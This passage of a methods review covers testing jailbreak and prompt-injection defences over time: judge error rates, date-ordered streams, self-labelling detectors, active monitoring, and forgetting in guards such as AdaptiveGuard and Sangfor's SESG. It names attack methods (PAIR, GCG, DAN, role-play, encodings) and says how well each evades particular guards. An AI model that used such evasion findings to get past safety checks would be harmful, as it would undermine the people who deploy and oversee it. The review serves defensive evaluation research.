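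*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits set for their work, accounts for clustering by resampling whole tasks when it calculates confidence intervals. A jailbreak benchmark could resample whole strategies in the same way, although with only six strategies the interval would be rough.

Some attacks also give different results from one run to the next. Xu and colleagues generated ten attack prompts for each of 12 harmful questions and calculated the standard deviation of the outcomes, which is zero if all ten succeed or all ten fail and 0.5 if half succeed. ReNeLLM averaged 0.44 and PAIR 0.31, the two highest values among 13 attacks. Both attacks are in RapidResponseBench. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of randomness in jailbreak testing, cites earlier evidence that trivial changes in procedure can shift safety scores and that reliable estimates need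 several runs. These runs would be in addition to the repeats needed to measure how much the choice of observed example affects results.

In the Security Cube results, some defences do well on average but fail against particular attacks. Hidden State Guard looks for signs of an attack in the target model's internal activity. With Mistral-7B as the target, it cut the ASR by an average of 88% across the 13 attacks. But it stopped only 32% of the successes of ActorBreaker, a multi-turn attack, leaving an ASR of about 52%. It cut the ASR of Multijail, which translates requests into other languages, by only 20%. With Llama-3-8B as the target, Llama Guard was more uneven, stopping two of the attacks completely but having no effect on PAIR or AutoDAN-Turbo. A benchmark should report the result for each strategy and highlight the worst one.

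### How judge errors distort the score

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the ASR a tester should expect to measure when the judge makes mistakes:

measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true ASR, TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly counts as successful attacks.

If a defence stops every attack, α is zero and the measured ASR equals the judge's false positive rate. With a judge that recognises 95% of harmful answers and wrongly counts 2% of harmless ones as harmful, a true ASR of 60% measures as 57.8% and a true ASR of zero measures as 2%. No defence could then score more than a 29-fold reduction from that 60% baseline.

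Missed attacks distort the fold reduction less than false alarms do. A judge that never raises a false alarm but recognises only half of the harmful answers halves the measured ASR both before and after the update, so the fold reduction stays the same. This is one reason to prefer a judge with few false positives in a before-and-after test. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* makes the same choice for the more general reason that a test shouldn't count harmless behaviour as a jailbreak. Some of the older judges it examined fell well short of this standard, including a rule-based one with a false positive rate of 23%. Another judge missed 74% of jailbreaks, which would make a true ASR of 60% look like 16%.

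The formula is harder to apply when the judge's error rates change with the defence. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two hypothetical systems that both have a true ASR of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured ASRs are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more harmful answers on the first system and raises more false alarms on the second. They also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook a safe kind of answer from Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, for a harmful one.

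An adaptive defence can change the error rates too. When an input guard blocks a prompt, the target writes no answer for the judge to misread. Guard Fine-tuning's very low ASR on familiar attacks therefore suggests that few judge errors remained after the update. Before the update, some apparent successes may have been harmless answers that the judge misread, and blocking those prompts would count as an improvement without preventing any harm. Defense Prompt leaves the target to write its own refusals, which a judge can still misread, so the same judge could give Defense Prompt a higher ASR than Guard Fine-tuning even if both stopped every attack.

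### How unreliable are the judges?

The most pessimistic evidence comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026), which collected 6,642 human ratings of answers to harmful requests and compared them with four automated judges. It concluded that the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. It also found that judge errors inflate the ASR of some attacks. Best-of-N, for instance, can try up to 10,000 versions of a request, and each harmless answer gives the judge another chance to label it harmful by mistake.

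Judges' near-chance accuracy here may not extend to all answers, because Schwinn and colleagues collected ratings only for answers that another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This removed plain refusals, which are usually easy to classify, and left unusually difficult cases. By the paper's counts, people rated 1,437 of the flagged answers as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, so more than three quarters of StrongREJECT's flags in this sample were wrong. The percentages printed beside these counts are reversed, but the paper also notes that the lowest harm ratings were the most common, which supports the counts.

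Xu and colleagues report better results, measured by how far each judge's ASR was from the one based on human ratings. A system in which several language models discuss each answer was off by 0.34 percentage points, while Llama Guard was off by 8.33 points but used about one eighteenth as many tokens. An error of eight points hardly matters when the ASR is 60%, but it would be many times larger than the ASR itself after an update that brings it below 1%. The measure can also make a judge look more accurate than it is, because false alarms and missed attacks cancel out, so a judge that makes ten of each per 100 answers would have an error of zero.

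Schwinn and colleagues suggest correcting a measured ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that are correct. However, precision depends on how common successful attacks are. The judge with a 95% true positive rate and a 2% false positive rate has a precision of 99% when the true ASR is 60%, but only 32% when the true ASR is 1%. If an update lowered the true ASR from 60% to 1%, a developer who reused the precision measured before the update would correct far too little. The correction also leaves out harmful answers that the judge missed.

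Solving the earlier formula for the true ASR gives a correction that takes both kinds of error into account:

α = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

*ScopeBench* uses an equivalent formula for rule violations by agents, but treats the result as a check on its main estimates. This caution makes sense when rates are low, because the corrected ASR then depends heavily on the judge's false positive rate. If the measured ASR is 3% and the judge recognises 95% of harmful answers, the corrected ASR is 2.1% with a false positive rate of 1%, 1.1% with a rate of 2%, and zero with a rate of 3%. A tester would need a large set of human ratings to tell which false positive rate is right.

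More judgements from a poor judge don't necessarily help. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) develops a statistical test of whether a model is safe enough that accounts for the judge's errors. In simulations, the test kept the chance of wrongly approving an unsafe model below 5% even when the judge's false positive rate was 70%. But as that rate rose, the test became less likely to approve safe models, and eventually the judge's errors outweighed the benefit of many judgements.

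After a successful update, it is simpler to check the judge's verdicts by hand. If the judge reports five successful attacks in 600 attempts, a person can read all five answers. Checking a random sample of the answers the judge marked harmless would give some idea of how many harmful ones it missed.

### Attacks that were already failing

Low starting ASRs cause a different kind of floor effect. If an attack never succeeds, as with many-shot jailbreaking on GPT-4o, an update has nothing to improve, but weak attacks that sometimes succeed can also distort the average. In the Security Cube tests, Best-of-N succeeded 11% of the time against Llama-3-8B. The published rates move in half-point steps, which suggests 200 requests and therefore only 22 successes for a defence to prevent. Preventing one of them adds 4.5 percentage points to the reported percentage reduction in ASR, compared with about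 half a point for an attack that starts near 100%. An average that weights all attacks equally gives those 22 successes as much influence as the 190 or so of a strong attack.

The problem gets worse as target models improve. In the Security Cube tests, the LLM-Adaptive attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against each of the four oldest models but never against o1-mini, Qwen2.5-Max or Gemini 2.0 Flash. CipherChat, which uses the same kind of encoding as RapidResponseBench's Cipher attacks, succeeded 0.5% of the time against o1-mini. Newer models have since replaced all of these models. To measure adaptation on a current model, a tester first has to find attacks that still work on it, and should report each attack's starting ASR.

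## Testing on attacks in the order they appeared

Suppose customers try the theatre trick on the bookshop's assistant in spring, the radio play in summer and crossword clues in autumn. In December, a tester shuffles the year's attacks, trains a guard on 80% of them and tests it on the rest. The guard blocks nearly every crossword request in the test because it trained on dozens of others, including some that arrived later than the ones in the test. When the first crossword request arrived in autumn, there were no others to train on.

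*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review, calls this problem temporal bias, which occurs when some training examples are newer than some test examples. A random split measures how well a guard handles attacks from the same mixture it was trained on. A developer about to deploy the guard needs to know how it will handle future attacks, and only a split by date can show that. This requires dated attacks, and the review notes that a single snapshot can't show change over time, however a tester divides it.

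### Predict first, then update

A test in date order repeats the before-and-after comparison many times:

1. Train the guard on an initial period, such as January.
2. Have it classify the next batch, such as the first week of February.
3. Score those predictions.
4. Update the guard, using only information that a developer would have had by then.
5. Move on to the next batch.

If D_t is the guard at the start of week t and B_t is that week's batch, then

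score_t = Score(D_t, B_t), and only afterwards D_(t+1) = Update(D_t, B_1, …, B_t).

The tester uses each attack to test the guard before adding it to the training data. As a control, the tester also runs an unchanged copy of the first guard on the same batches.

The tester knows the correct label for every message, but the developer being simulated does not. When a prompt arrives, the guard has only its text. Qian and colleagues apply this restriction to their monitor for unknown attack sources, which gets no feedback during the stream on whether an attack succeeded. After the model answers, the developer can also inspect the answer. Human reviewers label some messages later still, but most are never reviewed.

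Delayed labels can change the result a great deal. Suppose 50 crossword requests reach the bookshop each week, and all of them succeed until the guard has trained on some. If staff label each week's requests at the weekend and retrain the guard at once, 50 get through, but 200 do if labelling takes three weeks longer. The final guard may be equally good in both cases, so only scores taken during the test show the difference.

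Early labels can also be wrong. *Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog* (2025) studies detectors of vulnerable software, where code that looks safe may later turn out to have a flaw. It distinguishes between the score researchers measure using the data available at the time and the score a deployed detector would get over the following period. On the second measure, five detectors showed no significant trend as more years of data accumulated. Similarly, a jailbreak that nobody noticed in March would be labelled harmless in the March training data. If a tester corrects that label in hindsight and then replays March, the guard is trained on information its developer didn't have at the time.

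### How JailbreaksOverTime reconstructs 2023

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test of this kind for jailbreaks. Its dataset combines three sources and has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries, dated from February to December 2023.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted reusable jailbreaks and voted on them. Piet and colleagues recovered the vote counts from 188 archived copies of the site and found 76 suitable jailbreaks, each with a slot for a harmful request. They had no record of how often people used each one, so they simulated it by drawing ten jailbreaks for each day. Each draw had an even chance of imitating a novice, who picks whatever is popular, or an experienced user, who follows trends. If v_i is the net number of votes for jailbreak i and v_i′ is how fast that number is growing,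 then

P(novice picks i) = v_i / Σ v_j,

P(experienced user picks i) = v_i′ / Σ v_j′,

where negative values count as zero.

Another 900 or so come from JailbreakHub, a collection of prompts from Reddit, Discord and two prompt-sharing sites. Piet and colleagues found its labels too inaccurate for training a detector. Many of the supposed jailbreaks were long role-plays written to obtain one explicit story, and nobody could reuse them for anything else. The researchers filtered 2,674 prompts by keyword, checked them by hand and kept about a third.

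The harmless queries are WildChat messages from the same months. Piet and colleagues generated an answer to each one, ran a toxicity filter over the answers, read the 1,200 prompts whose answers it flagged, and found 54 jailbreaks among them. They also put a different harmful request into each jailbreak that had an empty slot, so that a detector couldn't succeed by recognising the requests.

The stream uses real dates but partly invented traffic. Two of the 76 JailbreakChat prompts were never drawn, so 74 templates account for about 3,000 attacks, or roughly 40 each. A random split would put copies of nearly every template in both the training and test data. Ordering by date keeps a template out of the training data until it first appears, but later appearances differ from earlier ones only in the harmful request, so they provide the easiest level of held-out testing. Each template also enters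 the stream only on the day it gained the most votes, so the stream omits any earlier period when a few people were trying it.

### What happened to a fixed detector

Piet and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on the first month of data and did not update it after that. Its false negative rate, the share of jailbreaks it missed, rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

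They compared this detector with two that retrained every week. One used correct human labels for every message, which no company could afford. The other used human labels for the first month and its own predictions after that. The table gives the share of jailbreaks each detector missed over the whole test, at two limits on false positives.

| Detector | Missed at a 1% false positive rate | Missed at a 0.1% false positive rate |
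|---|---|---|
| Fixed after the first month | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The paper's headline result, a fall from 4% to 0.3%, is for the stricter limit. If about 3,500 of the jailbreaks date from after the first month, that fall means missing about ten of them instead of about 150. The fixed detector's rate is less certain because it varied by about two percentage points over ten training runs, while the retrained detectors' rates varied by less than a tenth of a point.

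The false positive rate needs more caution. A rate of 0.1% allows about 20 mistakes in 19,650 harmless queries, or two a month. Piet and colleagues also hold the rate fixed when they compare detectors, but a developer has to choose a threshold in advance and accept whatever rate follows. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested this with a malware detector. A threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless files in the first three months flagged 0.35% and 0.62% in two later months. The detector's AUC stayed above 0.998 throughout, so a tester who looked only at AUC would have missed the increase. With monthly retraining, the rate stayed below 0.2% in every month but one.

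All ten runs also start in February 2023, so they can't rule out "temporal luck". *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025), a paper on Android malware, uses this term for cases where the better of two detectors depends on the year chosen for training. *Drift Happens* (2026) suggests a fuller design, a grid with a row for each training cutoff and a column for each test period. This grid would show whether a jailbreak detector trained up to June gets worse as quickly as one trained up to March.

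### Why a detector can learn from its own labels

Self-labelling, in which a detector trains on its own predictions, can work when attacks change in small steps. Suppose customers alter the theatre request a little each week. The guard recognises this week's version because it resembles last week's, and training on it prepares the guard for the next. After 30 weeks, the guard may recognise a version that the original would have missed. But if customers switch overnight to crossword clues, the guard labels those requests harmless, and the retrained guard repeats the mistake.

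Piet and colleagues found mostly small changes in their data. The fixed detector's confidence declined gradually over the months on the jailbreaks that were hardest for it to detect. Other evidence on the pace of change is mixed. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that real users' jailbreaks have not become steadily more complex, which is evidence against a rapid arms race among ordinary users. But a simple new trick can still be unlike any attack a guard has encountered. In *LAMDA* (2025), a benchmark covering many years of Android malware, detectors got abruptly worse between 2016 and 2017.

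How well self-labelling worked also depended on how Piet and colleagues set it up. The table shows the share of jailbreaks missed at a 1% false positive rate when they changed parts of the design.

| Design | Fixed | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main design | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week of initial labels instead of a month | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| One week of initial labels, retrained every two months | 2.0% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
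| Retrained on only the least certain half of the data | 2.0% | 2.2% | Not reported |
| Only a final classification layer trained | 3.6% | 4.4% | 0.1% |
| TinyLlama, a model a third of the size | 6.5% | 5.4% | 0.3% |

In four of the five altered designs, retraining the detector on its own labels did worse than not retraining it. Some of these gaps are small, and Piet and colleagues ran each variation only once. At a 0.3% false positive rate, the detector with one week of initial labels did benefit from weekly retraining. Wherever they also tried human labels, the miss rate fell to 0.3% or less, so the prompts contained enough to learn from and the problem was the detector's labels.

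Those labels could be less accurate on real traffic, where jailbreaks may be rarer. About one message in six in JailbreaksOverTime is a jailbreak. If the detector catches 99.7% of jailbreaks and flags 0.1% of harmless messages, only about 0.5% of the messages it labels as jailbreaks are harmless. At the previous section's rate of 1,000 attacks per million harmless messages, the same detector would flag about 1,000 jailbreaks and 1,000 harmless messages, so about half of its jailbreak training examples would be harmless. The benchmark doesn't test whether self-labelling still works with that many wrong labels.

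### Active monitoring for abrupt changes

For attacks unlike anything in the training data, Piet and colleagues built a separate system that ignores what a prompt looks like and checks what it does. They call it active monitoring, and it needs no training or human labels:

1. A toxicity filter checks the model's answer, and the process continues only if the answer looks harmful.
2. GPT-4o-mini separates the prompt into a reusable template and the harmful request inside it.
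3. The system puts ten other harmful requests into the template, each seeking a different type of harm, and sends the results to Mistral-7B, a small open model.
4. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, the system labels the prompt a jailbreak.

In the bookshop, the monitor would take a theatre request that had revealed an ending and replace the title with those of ten other novels. If the assistant gives away many different endings, the template is a jailbreak. If it refuses, the first leak was probably a lapse. If it keeps naming the colonel's murderer whatever the title, the prompt worked for only one novel. Counting types of harm rather than harmful answers excludes this last case.

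At a 1% false positive rate, active monitoring missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, while the self-labelling detector missed 0.2%. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 4.1% covers only jailbreaks that obtained a harmful answer. If failed attempts are included, the monitor missed 18.5%, though a failed attempt does no harm.

The monitor did much better than the self-labelling detector on new kinds of attack. Piet and colleagues tested both on GCG and AutoDAN, two automated methods absent from the dataset. Among the prompts that obtained harmful answers, the monitor caught 79% of the GCG attacks and 51% of the AutoDAN attacks, while the detector caught 14% and 10%. Most of the monitor's misses came from the second step, because GPT-4o-mini had trouble separating a template from a request when part of the prompt was gibberish.

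Every adaptive defence assumes that someone notices the first successful attacks, and active monitoring is meant to do this. It runs after the model has answered, so it serves to find examples for the next update. A 1% false positive rate would mean 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless messages, and Piet and colleagues suggest having human analysts review what it flags instead of retraining on it automatically. They didn't add GCG attacks to the stream to measure how quickly the detector recovers once analysts supply examples, so the benchmark has separate tests for noticing a new attack and for learning from it.

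### Attacks missing from the stream

Piet and colleagues include only human-written jailbreaks that fit in one message and work with many harmful requests. This excludes Crescendo and PAIR. They justify the choice on the grounds that such jailbreaks take little effort to use and probably account for most real attempts. But it also removes some of the most likely sources of sudden change, so the gradual drift that makes self-labelling work may partly result from which attacks they included.

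They also assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to get around it. The attacks are from 2023, when people wrote them for much weaker models, so a rise to 5.5% in nine months is weak evidence of how fast a detector would go out of date in 2026.

None of the newer dated collections is a direct replacement. Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025), in *PrompTrend*, collected 198 attacks from online communities between January and May 2025. They tested the attacks as a single group on nine commercial models, without updating a defence between attacks, and 198 attacks over five months would make very small weekly batches. A larger version of WildChat could supply harmless queries up to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge unexplained spikes in its later traffic and used only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of them. Combining the two sources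 would therefore mean relying on the least trustworthy part of WildChat.

The largest recent set covers prompt injections rather than jailbreaks. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) published 32,187 injections that a deployed browsing agent encountered on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. Each has a date and a copy of the page without the injection, so a tester could train a detector on data up to any month and test it on the next. However, a page entered the collection only if an existing classifier or one of 25 text patterns flagged it, and three language models then voted on whether it contained an injection. The set therefore lacks injections that evaded all of these checks, which are the ones that would test a detector's response to abrupt change.

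### A stream with one kind of attack

*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, from August 2026, also tests a defence on a stream, but the stream is artificial. For each prompt, a language model names the form of the attack, retrieves up to two matching rules from the defence's memory and decides whether to refuse. A judge then scores the answer. If the attack succeeded, the system writes a new rule about its form, such as one to refuse nested role-play that asks for harmful instructions.

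The attack success rate (ASR) fell to near zero after the first batch of 20 in tests on Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each attack method, the table shows that model's ASR without a defence, its ASR over the whole stream, and the number of successes expected in one undefended batch.

| Attack | No defence | With the rule memory | Expected successes in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 25.7% | 0.1% | 5 |
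| ReNeLLM | 28.5% | 0.1% | 6 |
| FlipAttack | 10.3% | 0.1% | 2 |
| CodeChameleon | 5.1% | 0.8% | 1 |

Few CodeChameleon attacks would succeed even against an undefended model, so a batch with no successes is weak evidence that the defence works. The evidence is stronger with Qwen2.5-7B, a weaker model, where the rule memory cut CodeChameleon's attack success rate from 57.0% to 1.4%.

The lowest ASR the paper reports, 0.1% for three attacks, is hard to reconcile with the test's design. The requests come from AdvBench, which has 520, so a single success would give an ASR of 0.19% if each stream used every request once. The reported figure is lower, even though it includes early successes and the system can't write a rule until an attack has succeeded. One judge triggers learning and another measures the ASR, which may explain part of the mismatch.

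Even if the figures are exact, they come from streams that each repeat a single attack method, so a tester could shuffle the prompts without changing what the test measures. A fall to near zero shows that a rule written from one DeepInception attack blocks other DeepInception attacks. This is a useful in-distribution result from very few examples, but it isn't evidence that the defence keeps up as attackers change methods. By contrast, Ming and colleagues updated Sangfor's guard on six different threats in the order they had appeared in production.

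Joining the four streams end to end would make a harder test. The first batch after each switch would show whether rules from earlier methods help against a new one, and later batches how long the defence takes to recover. The combined stream should also include harmless messages, because the defence can refuse more of them as rules accumulate. After the memory had taken in all four attack methods, the defence refused 9.6% of a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as questions about how to "kill a process" on a computer, up from 3.6% with an empty memory. The paper attributes the increase to a classifier that mistakes such prompts for attacks, but those mistakes had no rules to trigger when the memory was empty.

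## Speed of adaptation and forgetting

Testing a defence only before and after one update doesn't measure how long the repair took or whether it weakened protection against earlier attacks. Suppose one bookshop takes a month to patch the theatre trick and makes the radio-play trick work again in the process. It can report the same improvement as a shop that patches the theatre trick overnight without weakening its other protections.

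### A definition with a deadline

Researchers who work on image classifiers have tried to define a good series of updates. Attackers make small changes to a picture so that the classifier mislabels it, and new kinds of attack keep appearing. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, cite a benchmark in which the best defence was only 3.3% accurate against the worst attack. They argue that researchers should therefore also judge a defence by how quickly it recovers.

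They call their setting continual adaptive robustness. The defender learns about new types of attack over time and updates the model, which has to stay within three limits:

- The error on unaltered images never exceeds δ_c.
- The error on attacked images never exceeds δ_u while an attack is unknown to the defender, or for a grace period, Δt, after the defender learns of it.
- At all other times, the error on attacked images never exceeds a stricter limit, δ_k.

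The bookshop, for example, might accept an attack success rate (ASR) of up to 30% for a week after it discovers a new trick, and up to 5% after that. Under the definition, the operator chooses these numbers, so even a very slow update rule could pass if the grace period were a year.

The grace period starts when the defender learns of the attack. If customers used a trick unnoticed for three months, the shop would still get its full week after discovering it. Dai and colleagues also define a harder goal, adversarial resilience, in which the grace period starts when the attacker first has the new attack. Under this definition, the defender sees only the altered inputs, without labels, whereas under continual adaptive robustness it gets a description of the attack and can generate its own training examples. A developer who finds a few strange prompts in live traffic is closer to the harder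 case.

### Calculating forgetting

Forgetting is a loss of performance on earlier attacks or ordinary inputs after a defence learns from new attacks. To measure it, a tester has to run every version of the defence against every attack. The table gives invented ASRs for the bookshop's guard, with bold marking the attack each update was meant to stop.

| Guard | Theatre | Radio play | Crossword |
|---|---|---|---|
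| Original | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| After the theatre update | **4%** | 25% | 50% |
| After the radio-play update | 10% | **5%** | 48% |
| After the crossword update | 22% | 8% | **6%** |

The final guard lets through 22% of theatre requests, over five times as many as it did after the first update. Three separate before-and-after tests would not reveal this increase. They would show only that the ASR fell from 40% to 4% for theatre requests, from 25% to 5% for radio-play requests and from 48% to 6% for crossword requests.

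For each earlier attack,

forgetting = ASR now − lowest ASR after any earlier update.

This gives 18 percentage points for the theatre trick and 3 for the radio play, an average of 10.5. The crossword trick has no value yet because no update has come after the crossword update. The numbers above the bold ones measure how much an update helps against attacks that the guard has not yet learned from. The theatre update cut the radio-play ASR from 40% to 25% before the shop had seen any radio-play requests.

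Small measured values of forgetting may be noise. If each ASR comes from 100 attempts, the change from 5% to 8% is three more successes, which could easily be chance. Using the lowest earlier ASR also exaggerates forgetting slightly, because the lowest of several noisy results is often low by chance. A tester can avoid this by comparing the current ASR with the one measured right after the defence was updated against that attack.

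Dai and colleagues describe two common ways to summarise results like those in the final row, the average over attacks and the worst case, which counts an input as a failure if any known attack succeeds on it. They consider the worst case more realistic for security, since an attacker will keep using whatever works. The final guard's average is 12%. Its worst-case rate, the share of novels whose ending a customer could get with at least one of the three tricks, is between 22% and 36%, depending on how often the tricks succeed on the same novels.

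### What happened to image classifiers

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) reports measured results in such a table. The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and introduced four attacks in turn. The ℓ2 attack limits the total change to an image's pixels, StAdv shifts pixels slightly out of place, ℓ∞ limits the change to any one pixel, and ReColor alters the colours. The table gives the classifier's accuracy under the simplest update, which trained it only on the newest attack, so higher numbers are better.

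| After training on | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | ReColor | Average, known attacks | Worst case, known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | **69.7%** | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| StAdv | 45.5% | **54.5%** | 6.1% | 42.0% | 50.0% | 41.1% |
| ℓ∞ | 70.5% | 11.2% | **41.6%** | 63.5% | 41.1% | 8.0% |
| ReColor | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | **69.0%** | 42.3% | 2.5% |

The classifier forgot almost everything it had learned about StAdv, and its accuracy on that attack fell from 54.5% to 3.9% in two rounds. Average accuracy did not reflect this loss. It rose slightly in the last round, while worst-case accuracy fell from 8.0% to 2.5%.

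Some forgetting was temporary. Accuracy on ℓ2 attacks fell by 24 points after the StAdv update, then recovered when the classifier trained on ℓ∞, a closely related attack. A tester who stopped after the second round would have reached a different conclusion from one who stopped after the third. This result shows how a single fixed order of attacks could favour one algorithm over another, as the position paper warned it may.

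Dai and colleagues also tried updates that mix old attacks into training, and they recorded how long each update took. The table compares the options when the fourth attack arrives.

| Update | Worst-case accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 2.5% | 3.1 |
| One known attack per batch, favouring those with the most errors | 29.4% | 2.3 |
| The same, with a penalty on unstable outputs | 34.9% | 3.4 |
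| The worst known attack on every image | 36.0% | 8.5 |
| Training from scratch on all four attacks | 37.4% | 61.1 |

The penalty, which they also used in all the earlier rounds, rests on a mathematical result. They prove that the difference in a classifier's loss under two attacks can't exceed a bound that grows with how far each attack can move the classifier's raw outputs. Training therefore minimises

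loss + λ × (largest distance between the outputs for the altered and original image),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With it, the update reached 34.9% in about an eighteenth of the time that full retraining needed for 37.4%. Whether the extra 2.5 points are worth another two days or so depends on the grace period. The result doesn't hold everywhere, since on two other image collections training from scratch did better than updating by a wider margin.

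The position paper mentions jailbreaks as another use for the same idea, but the numbers for image attacks don't apply to jailbreaks. An image attack of this kind has an exact mathematical description, so the defender can generate unlimited examples, which is rarely possible for a new jailbreak.

### AdaptiveGuard

*AdaptiveGuard* (September 2025) measures how quickly a jailbreak guard adapts to attacks and how much it forgets in the process. Researchers at two Australian universities and the toll-road company Transurban built the guard on GPT-2, a language model with 137 million parameters.

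The guard first decides whether a prompt x looks unfamiliar. It turns the prompt into a list of numbers, f(x), taken from one of the model's inner layers, and measures the distance to the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt in its training data:

d_c(x) = √[(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)],

where μ_c is the average for class c and Σ describes how the numbers vary together. If the smaller of the two distances exceeds a threshold, the guard treats the prompt as unfamiliar and trains on it, using the LoRA method from RapidResponseBench. The developers set the threshold so that 99% of the training prompts fall below it.

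AdaptiveGuard's main test applied ten jailbreak methods to harmful requests and kept the 992 prompts that the detector flagged. For each method, it set aside 50 prompts for testing and fed the rest, about 50, to the guard one at a time. AdaptiveGuard reached its best detection rate after a median of 2 updates, with a range of 2 to 38 across the ten methods. LlamaGuard, a much larger guard updated the same way, needed a median of 4, with a range of 4 to 44.

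These figures are weak evidence about speed because each guard's target is its own best score. Suppose guard A blocks 60% of attacks after two updates and never improves, while guard B blocks 80% after two and 90% after four. A reaches its best score in fewer updates, but B is at least as good at every point. This could affect the real results, since both guards tested often levelled off at lower rates on the harder attacks, such as requests in base64 or Zulu. With 50 test prompts, one extra detection at the 38th update is also enough to raise the figure from 2 to 38. A fairer comparison would count the updates needed to block a fixed share of attacks, such as 90%, and report every case that never reaches that share.

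Each update used one prompt, so the medians are numbers of examples, not times. An update took 0.6 seconds for AdaptiveGuard and 2.0 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter LlamaGuard, so four LlamaGuard updates would take about eight seconds. Finding the examples would take far longer. The test also starts from prompts the detector has already flagged, so attacks it misses don't lower its measured speed.

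The detector's false alarms could be a bigger problem in deployment. It caught 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks, which implies it flagged about 3.5% of the ordinary prompts. With 1,000 attacks for every million harmless messages, as in the earlier examples, it would flag about 35,000 harmless messages and 955 attacks. The paper doesn't mention anyone checking whether flagged prompts are harmful before the guard trains on them.

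It is also unclear how new the ten methods were to the detector. Before the test, the developers trained it to separate ordinary prompts from 17,176 prompts in JailbreakV-28k, a public collection of jailbreaks. They used these only to teach the guard what unfamiliar text looks like, not to label prompts as safe or unsafe, but they don't report checking whether the collection also contains the test methods or templates. Two of the ten, AIM and DAN, are very widely copied, so some overlap is plausible, and it would mostly inflate the 95.5%.

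### Did AdaptiveGuard forget anything?

The developers measured forgetting on 954 ordinary prompts, 640 of them harmful. AdaptiveGuard's F1 changed by no more than 0.4 points after the updates. Its median F1 after the updates was 85%, compared with 80% for the best LlamaGuard, but this difference doesn't measure forgetting. AdaptiveGuard's original training prompts came from Aegis, the same collection as the test prompts, which would give it an advantage before any update.

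However, F1 is a poor way to detect over-blocking here, because two thirds of the prompts are harmful. Counting harmful prompts as the positive class, as is usual, a guard that flagged all 954 would have an F1 of

2 × 640 / (2 × 640 + 314) = 80.3%.

The developers also tried updating all of AdaptiveGuard's weights instead of using LoRA. This version caught every test attack from all ten methods, and its F1 on ordinary prompts was between 80.0% and 80.1%. A guard that flags nearly everything would get almost exactly these results. The updates contained only jailbreaks, so they gave the guard no examples of prompts to let through.

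The LoRA version did better, but an F1 of 85% can result from many error rates. A guard that caught all 640 harmful prompts could flag about 220 of the 314 harmless ones and still reach that score. AdaptiveGuard's false positive rate may be much lower, and a separate figure for harmless prompts would show whether it is.

In another experiment, the developers updated one guard on all ten methods in sequence, without resetting it. It blocked 100% of the test attacks for every method, or 98% on average if they stopped each round of training once the guard reached 95%. They conclude that the guard retains what it learned about earlier attacks. But they describe testing it on each method right after updating it on that method, which gives only the bold numbers in the bookshop's table. Retesting the final guard on all ten methods would show whether it had forgotten any.

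### Six rounds in production

Ming and colleagues publish the full table of F1 scores for Sangfor's system, Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails (SESG). Sangfor released the original guard, v0, on 30 March 2026 and updated it for six threats in turn. Bold marks the threat that prompted each update.

| Version | Classical Chinese | False territorial claims | Dangerous safety advice | Gambling help | Role-play | Mathematical notation |
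|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | 72.7 | 21.6 | 61.0 | 52.4 | 84.1 | 58.0 |
| v1 | **96.7** | 24.6 | 71.3 | 58.1 | 86.8 | 57.4 |
| v2 | 96.1 | **99.0** | 70.0 | 55.5 | 84.8 | 62.9 |
| v3 | 95.6 | 98.9 | **99.2** | 60.0 | 87.1 | 64.7 |
| v4 | 95.2 | 99.4 | 99.6 | **98.6** | 87.3 | 66.6 |
| v5 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 | **98.4** | 68.7 |
| v6 | 96.2 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 98.2 | 97.9 | **97.0** |

Forgetting is very small. v6 scored between 0.2 and 0.8 points below the best score for each earlier threat, or 0.5 below on average. The fall from 99.6 to 99.2 on the test for dangerous safety advice amounts to one more mistake, as the test has only 184 prompts.

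The method makes this result likely because each round trains a fresh copy of the base model on the data kept from all rounds so far, rather than continuing from the previous guard. Image researchers avoid full retraining because it can take days, but training Sangfor's 1.7-billion-parameter guard takes about six hours on eight high-end graphics processors. Starting fresh also lets staff discard a bad update without carrying its effects forward.

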